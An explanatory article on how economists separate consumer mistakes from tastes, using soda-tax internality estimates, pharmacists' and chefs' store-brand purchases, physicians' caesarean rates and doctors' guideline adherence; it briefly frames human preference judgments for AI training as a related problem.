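# Separating mistakes from tastes: how economists estimate what informed people would choose, and what AI training can take from it

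## Choices, mistakes and the money value of a mistake

Behavioral welfare economics measures how well off people are when some of their choices are mistakes. Economists ordinarily infer people's interests from what they buy. That inference goes wrong when a buyer does not know how a product affects their health, overlooks part of its price, or gives in to a temptation that they disapprove of at every other time. Since the early 2000s, economists have developed ways to estimate the size of such mistakes in money and to distinguish them from tastes that merely look odd to an outsider. Developers of AI systems face a related problem because they train those systems on people's judgments of which answer is better, and those judgments are sometimes mistaken too.

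### Reading welfare from choices

The economist Bernheim sets out three premises behind the usual inference from choice to welfare: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern that judgment, and people choose with the aim of benefiting themselves. If these premises hold, economists can answer a question about value by answering one about behavior. Suppose a policy leads a woman named Norma to eat a salad instead of a sandwich. To determine whether that is good for her, an economist only has to find out which of the two she would choose.

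Prices let economists infer from a choice how much something is worth to the buyer in money. If someone buys a litre of soda for $1.14, it was worth at least $1.14 to them. If they wouldn't have bought it for one cent more, it was worth about $1.14. Economists call this person a marginal consumer, a buyer whose choice would change with a small change in price. Marginal consumers matter a great deal in the standard theory because an analyst can use the price to estimate the value of the last litre sold.

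A false belief can lead people to choose something they like less. In Bernheim's example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She likes bananas better than apples and apples better than pears, but she misremembers the yellow box as holding bananas, so she takes it and gets the fruit she likes least. Her mistake is in her judgment about the box, which she wants only for its contents, and not in her taste in fruit. Bernheim holds that behavioral research has discredited some of these indirect judgments, which concern means, but none of people's direct judgments about the outcomes they care about for their own sake.

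A bottle of soda resembles the box. The drinker cares about taste and about later health, and has to guess how the bottle bears on health. Someone who guesses too low buys too much by their own standard. To keep the two standards apart, Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, work with two utilities. Decision utility is the ranking of options that a person's actual choices maximize, mistakes included. Normative utility is the ranking the person would act on if fully informed and free of the biases in question. (Whether people carry a single unbiased ranking around with them is a matter of dispute, and Bernheim doubts it.)

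When the two rankings differ, people impose costs on themselves. Such a cost is called an internality, by analogy with an externality, which is a cost imposed on others. An internality includes only the harm that a person fails to take into account. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019) stress in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?* that a person may know exactly what soda does to the body and drink it anyway because the pleasure outweighs the risk. That person makes no mistake. If a litre does 50 cents' worth of damage to a drinker's future health and the drinker accounts for only 40, the internality is 10 cents. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2023) likewise argue in *Sin Taxes* that researchers need to measure how far buyers underestimate the harm, and that the total harm is no substitute.

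### Where the approach came from

Internalities entered the economics of taxation through research on cigarettes. Under the theory of rational addiction, which Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, smokers foresee their addiction and accept it, so only the harm they do to others can justify a tax. In 2001 Gruber and Köszegi's *Is Addiction “Rational”?* confirmed that smokers do look ahead, because smoking fell after American states had enacted a tax increase but before it took effect. But people who look ahead can still break their plans, as smokers do when they intend to quit and fail. Once Gruber and Köszegi built that inconsistency into the model, the best tax depended on internalities too. They put these at around $30 a pack, a hundred times the estimated externalities, and calculated that even modest inconsistency could justify raising the tax by at least a dollar a pack. The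 increase is so much smaller than $30 because a smoker with a modest bias already takes most of the damage into account.

O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, trace the word "internality" to a 1993 paper by Richard Herrnstein and colleagues. They illustrate the problem with a bag of potato chips that gives immediate pleasure v, has a price p, and brings a later health cost c. Judged from a distance, the person wants to buy whenever v exceeds c + p. In the shop, they multiply both costs, which come later, by a factor β below one, and buy whenever v exceeds β(c + p). If the price is $1, the health cost is $2 and β is 0.9, the person should buy only if the pleasure is worth more than $3, but buys if it is worth more than $2.70. Buying a bag when the pleasure is worth between $2.70 and $3 is a mistake that costs the buyer at most 30 cents.

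*A Reduced-Form Approach to Behavioral Public Finance* (Mullainathan, Schwartzstein and Congdon, 2012) showed that other errors can be described in the same way. An unbiased person buys when the benefit b exceeds the price p. A biased person buys when b + ε exceeds p, where ε is the size of the error in dollars. For the chip eater, ε is 30 cents. For a shopper who overlooks half of a 10-cent sales tax, it is 5 cents, and for someone who pays up to $8 for a herbal remedy that does nothing, it is $8. But if a loss really does feel worse to someone than an equal gain feels good, Mullainathan and colleagues count that feeling as part of b, not ε, because the person experiences it and has made no error about it.

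### Pricing the mistake

People buy soda by the litre, many times a year, so a measure of bias has to work for quantities as well as for single yes-or-no purchases. Allcott and colleagues use the money-metric bias, γ, which is the price cut that would lead an unbiased person to buy as much as the biased person does. The cut is compensated, meaning that the unbiased buyer pays γ less per litre but gives back the money this saves, so soda becomes cheaper relative to other goods without making the buyer richer. Equivalently, γ is the difference between what one more litre seems to be worth to the biased buyer at the moment of choice and what it is worth by that buyer's normative utility. The bias is positive for someone who buys too much and negative for someone who buys too little, such as a shopper who doesn't consider the electricity bill and so passes over efficient lightbulbs.

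Nobody observes γ directly, but it follows from quantities through the price elasticity, the percentage fall in the quantity bought when the price rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 1.5, a price cut of 10% raises purchases by about 15%. Run backwards, the same arithmetic converts an excess quantity into the price cut that would have produced it:

γ ≈ p × (proportional excess quantity) / elasticity

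Allcott and colleagues illustrate the step with a bias that raises purchases by 15% when the elasticity is 1.5. The bias then acts like a price cut of 15% / 1.5 = 10%. American households in their grocery data paid an average of $1.14 a litre for sugary drinks, which makes γ about 11 cents a litre. The formula is an approximation. In the logarithms that Allcott and colleagues actually use, the excess comes to 14% and γ to 10.6 cents, a difference too small to worry about here. (The exact elasticity is the compensated one, but for a good that takes up as little of the budget as soda the two hardly differ.)

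The elasticity is a greater concern, because any error in it directly affects the estimated bias. If it had been 0.75, the same 15% excess would have implied a γ of 23 cents. When buyers barely react to prices, only a large misjudgment would raise their purchases by 15%.

### What the mistake costs in a year

Suppose a buyer drinks 115 litres a year and would drink 100 without the bias. Only the extra 15 litres cause a loss, because the first 100 are worth their price even to a fully informed buyer. The loss is also less than the full price of those 15 litres, because the buyer still gets some enjoyment from them. Multiplying γ by all 115 litres ($13) or counting the full price of the extra 15 ($17) therefore greatly overstates the loss.

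Going litre by litre gives the right answer. The hundredth litre is worth just what it costs, $1.14, since an unbiased buyer would stop there. Litre 101 is worth a fraction of a cent less than its price, litre 102 a little less again, and so on down to litre 115, which is worth about $1.03. The loss thus climbs steadily from nothing to γ, and its average over the extra litres is half of γ:

yearly loss ≈ ½ × γ × excess litres = ½ × $0.114 × 15 ≈ $0.86

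On a graph, the money value of the mistake is the area of a triangle. Allcott and colleagues draw one demand curve for the purchases people make and a lower one for what the drink is really worth to them. The vertical distance between the curves is the bias. The triangle lies between the price line and the lower curve, from the quantity the person should buy to the quantity they do buy.

A loss of 86 cents is small for someone who spends $131 a year on soda, but the loss grows with the square of the bias, because a larger bias adds litres and also makes each extra litre a worse buy. Doubling γ to 23 cents doubles the excess to 30 litres and raises the loss to $3.42. Calculating the loss from the average bias can therefore understate the average loss. If half of all buyers have the doubled bias and the rest have none, the average bias is still 11 cents, but the average loss is $1.71, twice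 what it would be if everyone had an 11-cent bias.

This calculation doesn't depend on why the buyer errs. Ignorance of nutrition and weak self-control produce the same loss if they produce the same γ. Economists call γ and the elasticity sufficient statistics, meaning measurable quantities that are enough to compute a welfare effect without a full model of behavior. The economist Henrik Kleven traces the term to work by Raj Chetty in 2009, but cautions that the versions of the method researchers can carry out in practice do rest on a model of behavior. The soda triangle, for example, assumes that the demand curve is straight and that the bias is the same on every litre, and both assumptions need to be justified. Allcott and colleagues also warn that the statistics can change when a tax changes, so that today's values are a reliable guide only to modest reforms.

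### Whose mistakes a policy can correct

A tax or a label improves matters only through the people who change what they buy, so an analyst judging a policy needs to know the bias of these marginal consumers. The average bias over all buyers may be a poor estimate of it.

Suppose the government puts a one-cent tax on the $1 bag of chips. The unbiased customers who stop buying were almost indifferent to begin with, so each loses at most a cent. For the customers with β = 0.9 who stop, the bag was worth barely $2.70 against a true cost of $3, so each gains nearly 30 cents. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that a small tax greatly helps people who err and only slightly harms people who do not. Both groups pay the same price and are equally close to not buying, but the bag is worth different amounts to them. Mullainathan and colleagues draw the general lesson that when buyers can err, a marginal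 buyer is not necessarily indifferent. A marginal buyer values the product at p − ε, and the price alone does not reveal ε.

When buyers differ, Allcott and colleagues average γ across them, weighting each person by how much their purchases respond to the price. Suppose a market has two groups of equal size. People in the first misjudge soda by 30 cents a litre, and a certain price rise would lead each of them to buy one litre less a year. People in the second judge soda correctly and would each buy four litres less. The plain average bias is 15 cents, but only one of every five litres given up comes from the group that misjudges soda, so the average marginal bias is 30/5 = 6 cents. If the two groups' responses were swapped, it would be 24 cents. A tax based on the plain average could therefore be much too high in the first case and too low in the second.

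In a model of addiction by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, sights and smells that addicts associate with a drug trigger consumption whatever the price. The people who overconsume are then exactly the people who don't respond to a tax. The average marginal bias, which counts only people who do respond, is therefore zero however badly the addicts suffer, and the internality drops out of the formula for a corrective tax. To judge a warning label, an analyst needs the bias of the people who respond to the label, who may not be the ones who respond to prices.

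### The missing benchmark

The price and the 115 litres come from sales records, and the elasticity comes from how purchases change with prices. The 100 litres isn't in any record, because nobody has seen what the same buyer would have bought at the same moment without the mistake. Every method therefore needs a benchmark, a real or predicted person whose choices stand in for the unbiased ones. The benchmark can be an expert, such as a pharmacist shopping for medicine, or a prediction from surveys, such as how much soda people would buy if they had a dietitian's knowledge and complete self-control. Researchers can also give a random group of buyers the facts and see what they choose, or compare a person's choices at different times, such as when planning next week's snacks or looking back on a purchase after the weather has changed. *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, a set of teaching slides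 by Cohen (2021), gives the main weakness of several of these benchmarks. Experts may differ from other shoppers in more than their knowledge, people in an experiment may react to the experimenter's attention, and people might not do what they say they want to do. Allcott and colleagues add that buyers may forget the information they are given, or that it may correct only part of their error. It also isn't automatic that a person's earlier plans should count for more than what they want later. O'Donoghue and Rabin favour the earlier plans, whereas Allcott and colleagues allow a policymaker to give some weight to what the person wants in the moment as well.

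## Pharmacists, doctors and chefs as informed shoppers

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for 100 tablets of Bayer aspirin and $1.99 for 100 tablets of its own. The two products had the same active ingredient, dose and directions, and CVS encouraged customers to compare them. Economists can't tell from the prices alone whether people who bought Bayer got something for the extra $4.30, such as a more reliable product or peace of mind, or wrongly believed that Bayer worked better.

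Pharmacists know what is in headache tablets and also buy them for themselves. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) therefore used pharmacists as the unbiased benchmark, or normative consumer, for headache remedies, and used chefs for food. The researchers calculate that Americans would spend $44 billion less a year on packaged goods, or 22% less, if they always bought a comparable store brand, meaning a product that a retailer sells under its own name.

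### How the comparison works

The purchase records come from the Nielsen Homescan panel, whose members scan the barcodes of the packaged goods they buy. The records cover 77 million shopping trips by about 125,000 households between 2004 and 2011. Bronnenberg and colleagues surveyed panel members in 2008 and 2011 about their current or most recent occupation. In the second survey, they also asked respondents to pick the active ingredient in each of five national brands of painkiller from a list of six. The average respondent got 59% right, nurses 85%, pharmacists 89% and physicians 90%. Lawyers knew far less than nurses, despite having more schooling and higher pay. The groups of experts are small, since the main shopper was a pharmacist in only 151 households, a physician or surgeon in 111 and a chef in 137.

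The next step was to group national and store-brand products that share every attribute Nielsen records except brand and package size. Regular-strength aspirin tablets are one such group. The analysis includes a purchase only if panel members bought both a national brand and a store brand from the same group at the same chain in the same quarter, so the shopper probably had a choice between the two.

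The main estimates then compare shoppers in the same chain, local market and quarter, who face similar prices and shelf displays:

probability of choosing the store brand = constant + β × expertise + household controls + effects of chain, market and quarter

The household controls include income, age, race, household composition and home ownership. Richer households buy fewer store brands, so leaving out income would hide part of the effect of education and expertise.

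β measures the effect of information only if experts and other shoppers with the same measured characteristics would get the same value from a brand, an assumption economists call unconfoundedness. Under this assumption, a brand can still be better than its alternatives. If Bayer really is safer or more comforting, pharmacists should be willing to pay for that too, and only the gap between their choices and everyone else's counts as error.

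### What experts buy for a headache

The average household in the panel bought national brands for 26% of its headache pills, while pharmacists' households did so for 9%. The 9% may overstate how often pharmacists prefer a national brand, because another member of the household may have done the shopping or the store brand may have sold out. Among the 22 pharmacists who lived alone, the share was 5%.

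With all the controls included, pharmacists and physicians were 15 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to choose the store brand, and other health workers were 8 points more likely. Shoppers who could name all the active ingredients were 19 points more likely to choose it than those who could name none. The ingredient result is weaker evidence that knowledge affects choices, because thrifty people may read ingredient lists to save money but are much less likely to train as pharmacists for that reason.

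Knowing the ingredients explains only part of the experts' behavior. Among people who took the knowledge test, pharmacists and physicians had a store-brand share of purchases 16 points higher than everyone else's. Among those who named every ingredient correctly, the gap was still 11 points. It shrank to 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero, only among shoppers who also fully agreed that store brands are "just as safe". Bronnenberg and colleagues interpret this as evidence that occupation and survey answers capture the same thing, which they call information. But they concede that the right answer to the safety question is arguable. In 2006, for instance, a manufacturer recalled store-brand acetaminophen because some pills could contain metal fragments. Pharmacists may judge such risks better, and that judgment is harder to put on a label than an ingredient's name.

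### Could experts just have different tastes?

One check on whether pharmacists simply care less about brands is to compare the types of painkiller that health workers and other people buy. The shares of purchases going to ibuprofen tablets, aspirin tablets and four other types differed between the two groups by about 3 percentage points at most. Yet when health workers bought naproxen tablets, they chose the store brand 15 percentage points more often than other people did. Similar tastes in ingredients and pill types make it more plausible, though not certain, that the groups also have similar tastes in unrecorded attributes.

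Staff discounts or free samples might also explain pharmacists' choices. But among shoppers without a current job, those who had last worked as pharmacists or physicians were still 14 percentage points more likely to choose the store brand.

Perhaps the best check is whether pharmacists and physicians also buy more store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda, as they should if they are merely thrifty or dislike brands in general. Their store-brand share for these products was an estimated 0.2 percentage points higher than other shoppers', and the data rule out a lead of more than about 5 points.

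Chefs do less well on the same check, because they were 11 percentage points more likely than other shoppers to buy store-brand headache remedies. Bronnenberg and colleagues suggest that some of chefs' knowledge about food carries over to medicine. But this gap is almost as large as the one for salt and sugar, so a general liking for plain products would explain both. The evidence that knowledge drives the choices is therefore stronger for pharmacists than for chefs.

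The researchers also argue that any remaining difference in taste would make their estimates too low. Physicians presumably care more than most people about the quality of medicine, so if national brands were better, physicians should buy more of them. This argument is persuasive for quality but less so for comfort, since someone who understands drugs may have less need for a familiar name on the box.

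### From medicine to the rest of the supermarket

When chefs bought salt, sugar or baking soda, they chose the store brand 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household. The controls reduce the difference to 12 points. The share for other food workers was only 2 points higher than for the general public. Here too, shoppers who knew that table salt commonly contains added iodine, or that baking soda is sodium bicarbonate, were hardly more likely to buy the store brand.

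Bronnenberg and colleagues then repeated the analysis across 50 groups of health products, including the headache remedies. Shoppers who knew more about painkiller ingredients bought more store brands in 43 of the groups, and pharmacists and physicians did so in 34. On average, pharmacists and physicians were about a quarter less likely to buy the national brand. The effect of ingredient knowledge was strongest for medicines and weaker for first aid and eye care. Some professionals recommend national brands of contact lens solution.

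The pattern mostly disappears in food and drink. Chefs favored the store brand in 148 of 241 groups, and being a chef reduced the probability of buying a national brand by 2% on average. The pattern persisted mainly for simple products, such as sugar, baking mixes and dried fruit. Since even chefs pay extra for most branded food, the researchers conclude that misinformation explains little of the premium.

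That conclusion depends on chefs being right. If they share other people's misjudgments, comparing the two groups cannot reveal the error. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2020), in *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, give some reason to suspect shared errors. They ran blind taste tests in five Chicago-area supermarkets of one chain, comparing the chain's own cookies, Greek yogurt and ice cream with Oreos, Chobani and Breyers. Beforehand, 81% of participants agreed that the chain's food was at least as good as national brands, but only 44% expected to prefer it in the test. In fact, 72% did. The participants were volunteers and the chain's products were of high quality, so the result may not hold for store-brand food in general. But it shows that people can misjudge the taste of familiar foods, and the purchase records cannot rule out that chefs do too.

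### If everyone chose like an expert

Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate what the mistakes cost with a simple model of a shopper choosing between two brands. Let Δp be the extra price of the national brand, Δv the extra value the shopper expects from it, and Δw the extra value it really provides. The shopper weighs Δp against Δv but should weigh it against Δw. The difference between Δv and Δw is the error that Mullainathan and colleagues call ε. For example, if a shopper pays $4.30 extra for Bayer, expecting it to be worth $6 more than the store brand, and it is really worth only $1 more, the mistake costs the shopper $3.30.

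Ordinary shoppers' choices reveal Δv, and experts' choices stand in for Δw. The model links the two by assuming that true brand value is a fixed fraction λ of perceived value. If λ is 1, people make no mistake. If λ is 0, the brands are identical in every way that matters. Perceived values follow a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution whose spread is σ. The researchers infer σ from the national brand's markup, on the assumption that its maker sets the price that earns the most profit. They can then calculate λ from the shares of experts and ordinary shoppers who choose the store brand:

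λ = Δp / (Δp + σ × [logit(expert share) − logit(ordinary share)])

Here logit(s) is the natural logarithm of s/(1 − s). The researchers do this separately for each product group, but average figures for headache remedies show how it works. National brands sell for about 6 times their manufacturing cost and store brands for about 2 times, so Δp is 4 in units of cost, and the markup implies a σ of about 3.7. The store-brand share is 74% among ordinary shoppers and would be 88% if they chose as experts do, a difference of 0.96 in logits. That makes λ about 0.5, so the brand's advantage is worth roughly half of what shoppers think.

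The table gives the predicted effects if every household chose health products as a pharmacist or physician does and food as a chef does. All figures are percentages of current spending on the relevant products. The first figure in each cell is the effect at current prices, and the second is the effect after firms adjust their prices.

| Products | Profits of national-brand makers | Profits of retailers | Gain to shoppers |
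|---|---|---|---|
| Headache remedies | −18.8 / −14.1 | +5.3 / −1.0 | +3.8 / +15.0 |
| Other health products | −5.3 / −1.1 | +1.9 / −3.4 | +3.3 / +3.7 |
| Salt, sugar, baking soda | −1.8 / −1.6 | +0.8 / −0.8 | +0.2 / +2.6 |
| Other food and drink | −0.5 / +0.5 | +0.3 / −0.1 | +0.4 / −0.4 |

If all shoppers were informed and prices stayed the same, the national brands' share of headache pills would fall from 26% to 12%, and their makers would lose about half their profits. Shoppers would spend 14% less but gain only about 4%, because in the model those who switch give up something they enjoyed about the national brand. Makers, retailers and shoppers together would be worse off by about 10% of spending, because the model assumes that national and store brands cost the same to make. When a high markup drives shoppers away from a brand they slightly prefer, they lose that enjoyment and no resources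 are saved.

Most of the benefit to shoppers comes from lower prices. If customers were better informed, makers of national brands would cut their prices from 6 times cost to just under 4, and their market share would recover to 29%. Shoppers would then gain 15% of current spending, or about $430 million a year, compared with about $110 million if prices stayed the same. The 15% estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 6 percentage points.

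At current prices, shopping like an expert for all these health and food products would be worth only $7.92 a year to a household, so many people may sensibly not bother to learn more. Bronnenberg and colleagues describe the welfare and price results as suggestive illustrations. The model leaves out changes in advertising, the range of products and how much people buy. The panel members are also older, better educated and more sensitive to price than Americans in general, so the effect of information on other people could be larger or smaller.

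### When believing in the brand helps

The model also assumes that information changes what people buy without changing how much they benefit from each product. This may not hold for medicines. Suppose a man's headache eases more after taking Bayer because he believes in Bayer, and the additional relief is worth $6 to him. He pays an extra $4.30 for it and comes out $1.70 ahead. Convincing him that the tablets are equivalent would remove this benefit. A pharmacist who gets no such relief would buy the store brand, and an analyst who used the pharmacist as the benchmark would wrongly record a gain of $4.30 from informing the man.

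Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite research from 1981 and 2013 as evidence that drug brands have placebo effects. Economists cannot measure the size of these effects from purchase data, because a buyer who is merely mistaken and a buyer who benefits from the placebo make the same purchase.

Food brands may work in a similar way. *This Cannot Be a Private Label* found that people thought national brands tasted better when they knew which brand they were eating, but store brands tasted better when they didn't. This also complicates the blind taste tests in Chicago, because people know the brand when they eat cookies at home, so the blind result is not obviously the one that should count.

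### Giving ordinary shoppers the facts

If ordinary shoppers differ from pharmacists only in lacking a few facts, giving them those facts should make their choices more like pharmacists' choices. Carrera and Villas-Boas (2023) tested this in *Generic Aversion and Observational Learning in the Over-the-Counter Drug Market*. In 2012, they hung labels under the price tags of store-brand medicines, including those for pain, allergies and stomach trouble, for four weeks in six northern California stores of a national supermarket chain. They chose at random which types of medicine to label, and compared the change in sales with the change in six similar stores without labels.

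The labels in one store explained that the product matched the national brand. Depending on the medicine, they cited the shared active ingredient, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval, or the FDA's finding that the two drugs were equivalent. Labels in two other stores showed the price difference. In the remaining three, the labels gave the percentage of that store's customers who chose the store brand, or the percentage who chose the national brand.

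The facts about equivalence had no detectable effect. In sales records, the estimated change in the store-brand share was 1 point, with a standard error of 4. In loyalty-card data on customers who had bought such medicines before, it was −1 point, with plausible values no higher than 3. Price labels raised the share by an estimated 5 points, which could be chance, and they seemed to work better when they expressed the price difference as a saving. Showing the percentage of other customers who bought the store brand raised its share by 6 points, from about 45%. The increase was largest, at 8 points, among customers with no record of buying the store's version of a medicine.

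Carrera and Villas-Boas think the percentages worked because they reassured people who had never tried the store brand. In a survey of 298 customers, 94% had bought the national brand of their painkiller at some time, but only 65% had bought any generic version. Customers probably weren't imitating others for status, since people take painkillers in private. Labels giving the share of customers who bought the store brand had the same effect as labels giving the share who bought the national brand, so customers were probably not just taking the label as a hint to buy the product above it. But each type of label appeared in only one to three stores, so luck could have played a part. When the researchers reassigned the labels to stores and medicines at random in their data, 5.5% of the reassignments produced an effect on customers' choices as large as the one they had found.

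If we measured mistakes by how shoppers respond to the equivalence labels, we would conclude that they make none, but the comparison with pharmacists suggests a gap of 15 points. Both results could be right if most shoppers already know that the ingredients match but still have doubts about quality, or if shoppers don't notice or don't trust such labels. Bronnenberg and colleagues had warned that expertise includes knowing which facts matter and how to use them. Part of the gap may also be a difference in taste, which no label would remove.

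Tasting the products changed what shoppers bought more than printed facts did, at least for a while. In the week after the Chicago taste tests, the store brand's share of participants' purchases rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 8 percent. Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders found that the increase fell to 8 points over the rest of the month and to 2 points over the following four months, possibly because people forgot what they had tasted.

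## Doctors as patients and other professionals deciding for themselves

Most people rely on a professional's advice when they decide whether to have an operation or what price to ask for a house. The professional knows more than they do, and may earn more from one piece of advice than from another. To estimate what clients lose by knowing less, economists compare what professionals get for themselves with what similar clients get, and interpret the difference as the effect of information.

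In *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, Levitt and Syverson (2008) made this comparison for home sales. After adjusting for recorded differences, they found that estate agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than other houses and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Commissions are the likely reason. If a seller pays a 6% commission and the seller's agent keeps a quarter of it, waiting for a bid that is $10,000 higher earns the seller $9,400 more but the agent only $150, so the agent has little reason to advise waiting. When agents sell their own homes, they keep nearly all the extra money. Han and Hong (2020) also attribute the gap to how commissions are structured, and cite a 2005 study by Rutherford, Springer and Yavas with the same finding.

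On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, but clients don't necessarily lose that much. Waiting has costs, and someone who starts a job in another city next month may sensibly accept less. Agents may also own houses with attractions that sales records miss, or work harder at showing them. The difference between a client's result and a professional's therefore has several parts:

gap = client's error − professional's error + difference in service + difference in tastes and costs

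An error here is the difference between what people get and what they would choose if fully informed. Clients may err on their own or because an adviser exploits their ignorance. Treating the whole gap as the client's error assumes that the other terms on the right-hand side sum to zero.

### Caesareans under two ways of paying doctors

American obstetricians who bill for each procedure typically earn more for a caesarean than for a vaginal birth. Estimates put the difference at about $370 to $500. A woman in labour can hardly get a second opinion, so she depends on her doctor's advice about whether to operate.

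Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, model the obstetrician's decision. An uninformed patient accepts whatever the doctor recommends. An informed patient refuses an unnecessary operation and thinks less of the doctor for suggesting it. The doctor doesn't know for certain whether a patient is informed. In the simplest version, with medical need and profit on a common scale, the doctor recommends a caesarean when the patient's need exceeds

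clinical threshold − π(1 − p) / 2p

where π is the extra profit from operating and p is the doctor's estimate of the probability that the patient is informed. If p is 0.9, the doctor lowers the threshold by only 0.06π. If p is 0.2, the doctor lowers it by 2π. When caesareans are the less profitable option, π is negative and uninformed patients get too few of them. The distortion disappears if the doctor is sure that the patient is informed, or has nothing to gain either way.

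California has hospitals with each kind of incentive. About 15% of births there take place in hospitals owned and run by a health maintenance organization (HMO), a type of insurer. The HMO pays 95% of its physicians a salary and bears the cost of any surgery, so its hospitals have reason to avoid caesareans.

Johnson and Rehavi matched birth and hospital records from 1996 to 2005 with the state's register of licensed physicians. They kept first births of single babies to mothers aged 24 to 45, in families where at least one parent had a college degree. That left 582,528 births, including 3,286 to physicians. They controlled for factors including the mother's age, education and race, the income of her neighborhood, and medical risks such as high blood pressure or a badly positioned baby.

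| Place of birth | Caesarean rate, physicians | Caesarean rate, other mothers | Difference after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMO-owned hospitals | 31.0% | 26.1% | +3.5 points |
| Other hospitals | 27.4% | 29.1% | −2.0 points |

After controls, physicians had nearly the same caesarean rate in HMO-owned hospitals as in others, while other mothers' rate was 4.9 points lower in the HMO-owned ones. A dislike of surgery can't easily explain this, because physicians who disliked surgery should have had fewer caesareans everywhere. But the reversal is based on only 520 physicians who gave birth in HMO-owned hospitals, and the estimated 5.5-point change in the gap between the groups has a standard error of 2.3. Mothers also chose their insurer, so physicians and other mothers may have chosen hospitals differently. Johnson and Rehavi can't rule this out, though both groups were equally likely to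 use the hospital nearest their home, which makes it less probable.

Outside the HMO-owned hospitals, the whole difference came from caesareans that doctors decided on after labor had begun. Physicians' rate of these was 2.2 percentage points, or 11%, lower than other mothers', while their rate of scheduled caesareans was the same. Most of the gap remained when Johnson and Rehavi compared mothers within the same hospital. In Texas, where later records name the obstetrician, physicians' caesarean rate was 2.5 points lower than that of other patients of the same obstetrician, though this estimate is imprecise. Knowing which hospital or doctor to choose therefore seems to account for only a small part of the gap.

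### Knowledge, courtesy or taste?

The Texas data also record physicians' specialties. Among physician mothers who worked in surgery, anesthesiology or a field that cares for mothers and newborns, the caesarean rate was 4.1 points lower than among non-physicians. Among those in other specialties, it was only about 1 point lower. This comparison helps isolate the effect of knowledge, because all physicians have high status and colleagues who might do them favors, but only some know much about childbirth. When the father was a physician, the rate was 1.9 points lower than in non-physician families if his specialty was relevant, but about 2 points higher if it was not. Lack of relevant knowledge might explain why the rate in the second group was no lower than in non-physician families, but not why it was higher.

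The higher cost of time off work doesn't seem to explain why physicians had fewer caesareans, since self-employed women face similar costs and had about as many as other educated women. Physicians also weren't avoiding medical intervention in general, since they were more likely to have labor induced and to receive an epidural. Fear of lawsuits could explain the difference only if obstetricians thought physicians in the relevant specialties were especially unlikely to sue.

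Better care from colleagues is harder to rule out. Physicians who gave birth outside HMO-owned hospitals had fewer serious tears (by 1.2 percentage points, against an average of 8.9%) and fewer infections (by 1.2 percentage points, against 4.5%). Their babies also had fewer injuries. These results suggest that physicians got better treatment and were not just taking more risks to avoid surgery. But an obstetrician who spends extra time with a colleague could produce the same results. Hospital charges for physicians were 2.6% lower than for other patients in the same hospital, so any extra attention would have to be unbilled.

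Even if information explains the entire gap, the gap doesn't measure bias as the soda estimate does. An analyst can't divide the 7% difference in caesareans by a price elasticity to get γ, because the adviser's pay affected the advice the patient was following. In the model, removing the financial incentive would close the gap even if no patient learned anything. Johnson and Rehavi's results therefore support both informing patients and changing how hospitals and doctors are paid.

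### Doctors who depart from the guidelines

Other studies of physicians as patients have found smaller benefits from knowledge, or none. Frakes, Gruber and Jena (2021) compared physicians in the American military with other military personnel on several kinds of care that health policy specialists consider low-value, meaning that it does patients little good, and several kinds they consider high-value. Physicians were only slightly more likely to avoid low-value care and receive high-value care. The researchers concluded that informing patients better would do little to improve the use of care. The small gap could also mean that physician-patients share the habits of the physicians who treat them, in which case the comparison would miss any mistakes they have in common.

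In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close family followed guidelines on prescription drugs less often than similar people did. Most explanations of poor adherence would predict the opposite. The researchers used Swedish records on 5.9 million people to study 63 official guidelines, such as one recommending statins 12 to 18 months after a heart attack. For each guideline, they identified the people it applied to and checked pharmacy purchases to see whether they had followed it. They then compared people who were doctors, or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child, with other people of similar age, income and education.

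People without a doctor in the family followed the guidelines 54.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for similar people with one. Those with a doctor in the family were less likely to follow 41 of the 63 guidelines, and the difference was clear for 20 of those. They were clearly more likely to follow only three of the other 22. Doctors themselves were 8.4 percentage points less likely to follow the guidelines than people without a doctor in the family.

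Easy access to drugs is not enough to explain this, because doctors' families were less likely to follow guidelines in favor of taking a drug (by 2.9 points) as well as guidelines against taking one (by 3.4 points). Income doesn't explain it either. Relatives of people in other well-paid professions tended to follow the guidelines more closely, and the gap for doctors' families grew slightly when the researchers controlled for income and education.

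Finkelstein and colleagues think that doctors' families may have the knowledge or confidence to disregard advice they don't think serves them. The gap was largest, at 5.2 points, for guidelines on antibiotics. These favor narrow-spectrum drugs, largely to protect public health, even when a patient might prefer something more aggressive. During pregnancy, the gap was 2.3 points for drugs that women should take only when clearly necessary and 1.2 points for drugs they should not take at all.

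For other guidelines, however, the strength of the evidence made little difference. The gap was 3.7 points where the evidence was weaker and 3.4 points where it was strongest, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors may know about exceptions that a general rule leaves out, but they may also be overconfident. Finkelstein and colleagues cite other research in which patients did worse when practitioners departed from prescribing guidelines. They also cite evidence that Swedes with a health professional in the family are healthier overall.

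If doctors are the normative consumers here, then ordinary Swedes follow the guidelines too often, but if the guidelines are the benchmark, doctors make more mistakes than their patients. We can't tell which is right from pharmacy records, because they cover purchases but not their effects on health. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore leave open whether experts are a suitable benchmark here.

### Financial advisers who believe their own advice

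*The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they advised their clients to. They traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, preferred expensive, actively managed funds and spread their money over too few investments. They chose expensive funds for themselves even though advisers often earn commissions on the funds they sell, which could have led them to recommend such funds only to clients.

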